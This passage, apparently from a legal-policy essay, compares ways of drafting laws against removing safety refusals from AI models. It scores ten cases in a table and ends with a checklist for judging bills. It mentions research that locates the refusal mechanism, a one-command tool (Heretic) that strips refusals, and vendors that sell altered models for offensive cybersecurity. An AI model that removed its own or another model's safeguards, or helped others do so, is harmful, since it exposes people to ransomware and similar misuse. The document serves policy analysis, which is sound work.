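The intent version does best, but these cases make it look better than it is because every supplier's purpose is obvious. A seller who disguised safety removal as security training would be easier to convict under the effect version. The use version catches nobody wrongly, but only because it catches nobody at all until someone traces a crime.

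The scores also depend on what the legislature wants. If it wanted to stop only the service for criminals, the marketing version would have one wrongful catch, the intent version two, the effect version three and the capability version five. A legislator who thinks red teams should be able to buy stripped models should probably not draft an effect test.

Three of the results deserve a closer look.

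#### The paper and the tool

Andy Arditi and his colleagues found in 2024 that a small part of a model's internal workings can determine whether it refuses. Using that finding to remove refusals took some expertise until Heretic, a free tool, reduced the job to one command. The researcher's code and Heretic have the same effect on a model, and both authors know it, so an effect test can't distinguish them. An intent test might, if a judge accepted that the researcher designed her code to explain refusals, but in *Reimerdes* the developers' reasons for writing DeCSS made no difference.

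Only an exemption reliably separates these two cases. The draft exempts the code that readers need to check a paper, and they don't need a one-command installer for that. The tool's author could still attach a short paper to his program, and a court would then have to decide how much of the code readers needed to check it.

#### The hosting site

Under the intent and effect versions, the hosting site's liability depends on what it knows. A prosecutor would point out that uploaders label these models. DeAlignAI, for instance, describes one of its GLM-5.3 files as "built for offensive cybersecurity" and says it has tested the model on writing ransomware. The site would answer that it stores millions of files and has examined hardly any of them. Both points are probably true, so the result is unclear.

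A bad penalty clause would make that uncertainty ruinous. ThreatDown, a security vendor, counted 22 million downloads of self-labelled altered models from Hugging Face in 30 days. If each download drew Minnesota's maximum penalty, the liability for that month would be $11 trillion. A site facing that liability would delete anything with a suspicious name. The draft clause instead sets its penalty too low. A site that ignored the law for 30 days would owe at most $300,000, at $10,000 a day, which Nvidia could easily pay. The power to order removal therefore matters more than the fine.

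#### The cloud firm

The capability version covers any service "capable of removing a covered safeguard". Every rented computer with a good graphics chip can do that. So can the home user's own computer, which means the shop that sold it to her would also have broken the law. This version may also cover Z.ai's original release. A drafter could add a condition about design, as the jammer rules do, but that would bring it close to an intent test.

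A capability ban causes less trouble when it names one harmful output. The ACLU of Minnesota's *HF 1606* (2026) supports the state's ban on nudification tools, although civil-liberties groups are usually wary of restrictions on software. A narrower way to involve cloud firms is to place duties on companies that run models for customers. A commentary for the Combating Terrorism Center argues for this, after a pilot benchmark showed almost no guardrails left on altered models. Such a duty would cover how a firm treats its customers rather than what its machines can do.

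### A combined version

The effect version is the best base for a combined test, since it covers disguised sellers and unlabelled files. Its wrongful catch and its two unclear results each need a different repair:

> No person shall provide, or offer to the public, a product, service, model or access to a model, knowing that a principal effect of it, or of an earlier alteration to it, is to remove a covered safeguard from a covered model. A site that stores files for others breaks this rule only if it keeps a file available for more than 48 hours after receiving a notice that identifies the file. A firm that rents out computers breaks this rule only if it disobeys a court order that names a customer.

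The list of covered models and the exemptions now apply. A legislature could also insert "for payment" after "provide", and the last column gives the results with that change.

| Case | Effect alone | Combined | Combined, paid supply only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service for red teams | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Service for criminals | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Free tool | Caught | Caught | Not caught |
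| Paper with code | Caught | Not caught | Not caught |
| Safety institute | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught |
| Cloud firm | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught |
| Hosting site | Unclear | Not caught before notice | Not caught |
| Censorship remover | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught |
| Medical firm | Unclear | Not caught | Not caught |
| Home user | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught |
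| **Misses / wrongful catches / unclear** | 0 / 1 / 2 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 / 0 |

The perfect score deserves suspicion because it is partly due to the author writing the clause with these ten cases in mind. The medical firm falls outside the clause only because a model with 8 billion parameters would probably not be dangerous enough for the list. If the firm had fine-tuned GLM-5.3, its position would still be unclear. Someone who trained a capable base model to answer everything would also fall outside the clause.

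The red-team service could stay in business by changing how it sells. Abliteration's *Developer-Controlled Security AI* page already limits use to authorised security testing and research, and requires "explicit written authorization for any target systems". To qualify for the exemption, the company would have to collect those authorisations and check who its customers are. The company also promises on that page to investigate abuse, but it keeps neither queries nor answers, which probably makes this difficult.

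Limiting the rule to paid supply would keep the law away from published code, where the free-speech objection is strongest, and from hobbyists who share their work. But the rule would not cover the free tool or DeAlignAI's downloads, and sellers would look for ways to call a payment a donation. A legislature mainly worried about models too large to run at home might accept this limit, but one worried about the spread of altered models in general should reject it.

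The repairs make the clause much more complicated. Under the effect version, a court has to decide what the alteration mainly does and whether the supplier knew. Under the combined version, it may also have to decide whether the model was on the list that day, whether the recipient qualified for an exemption and whether a notice identified the right file. Congress would also have to fund an agency that could test new models within days of their release.

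The list also narrows the law considerably. In the 10a Labs study, 41% of the models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and few of those would qualify today. This is mostly an advantage, because it limits the law to the models that matter, but small models keep improving, so the agency would have to retest them.

A shorter clause would be easier to obey and to explain to a jury. If Congress did not fund the testing, the intent version with the same exemptions would be the better choice, because it needs no list and carries slightly less constitutional risk than the effect version.

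### A checklist for judging a bill

1. Read the verbs. "Distribute" misses hosted access, "alter" misses resellers, and "manufacture" may include the home user.
2. Find out which refusals the bill protects. If it has no list of hazards, a firm that removes Chinese political censorship may be breaking the law.
3. Look for the mental element. If the bill has none, or only "should know", the medical firm is at risk.
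4. Imagine that the seller's website is blank. If the bill no longer applies, it contains only a marketing test.
5. Check whether a prosecutor needs a completed crime. If so, the bill will do little until investigators can trace crimes to particular models.
6. Try the bill on a rented computer and on the developer's original release. If either breaks the law, the bill bans a capability, whatever its title.
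7. Ask how anyone will measure the removal. Work by Sokhansanj, cited in the 10a Labs study, found that altered models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests, so a rule covering only models that refuse fewer than 20% would miss some deliberate alterations.
8. Put a graduate student through the research exemption. She should be able to publish her code and send weights to a named colleague without a lawyer.
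9. See what sites and cloud firms must do. A duty to remove an identified file is workable, but a duty to search for altered models will cost lawful users their files.
10. Multiply the penalty by a realistic number of customers, downloads or days. The result should exceed the seller's profit and stay below the trillions.
11. Check who can bring a case if the federal government declines to.
12. Look for an expiry date, and for any power that lets an agency add new subjects to the list of hazards.
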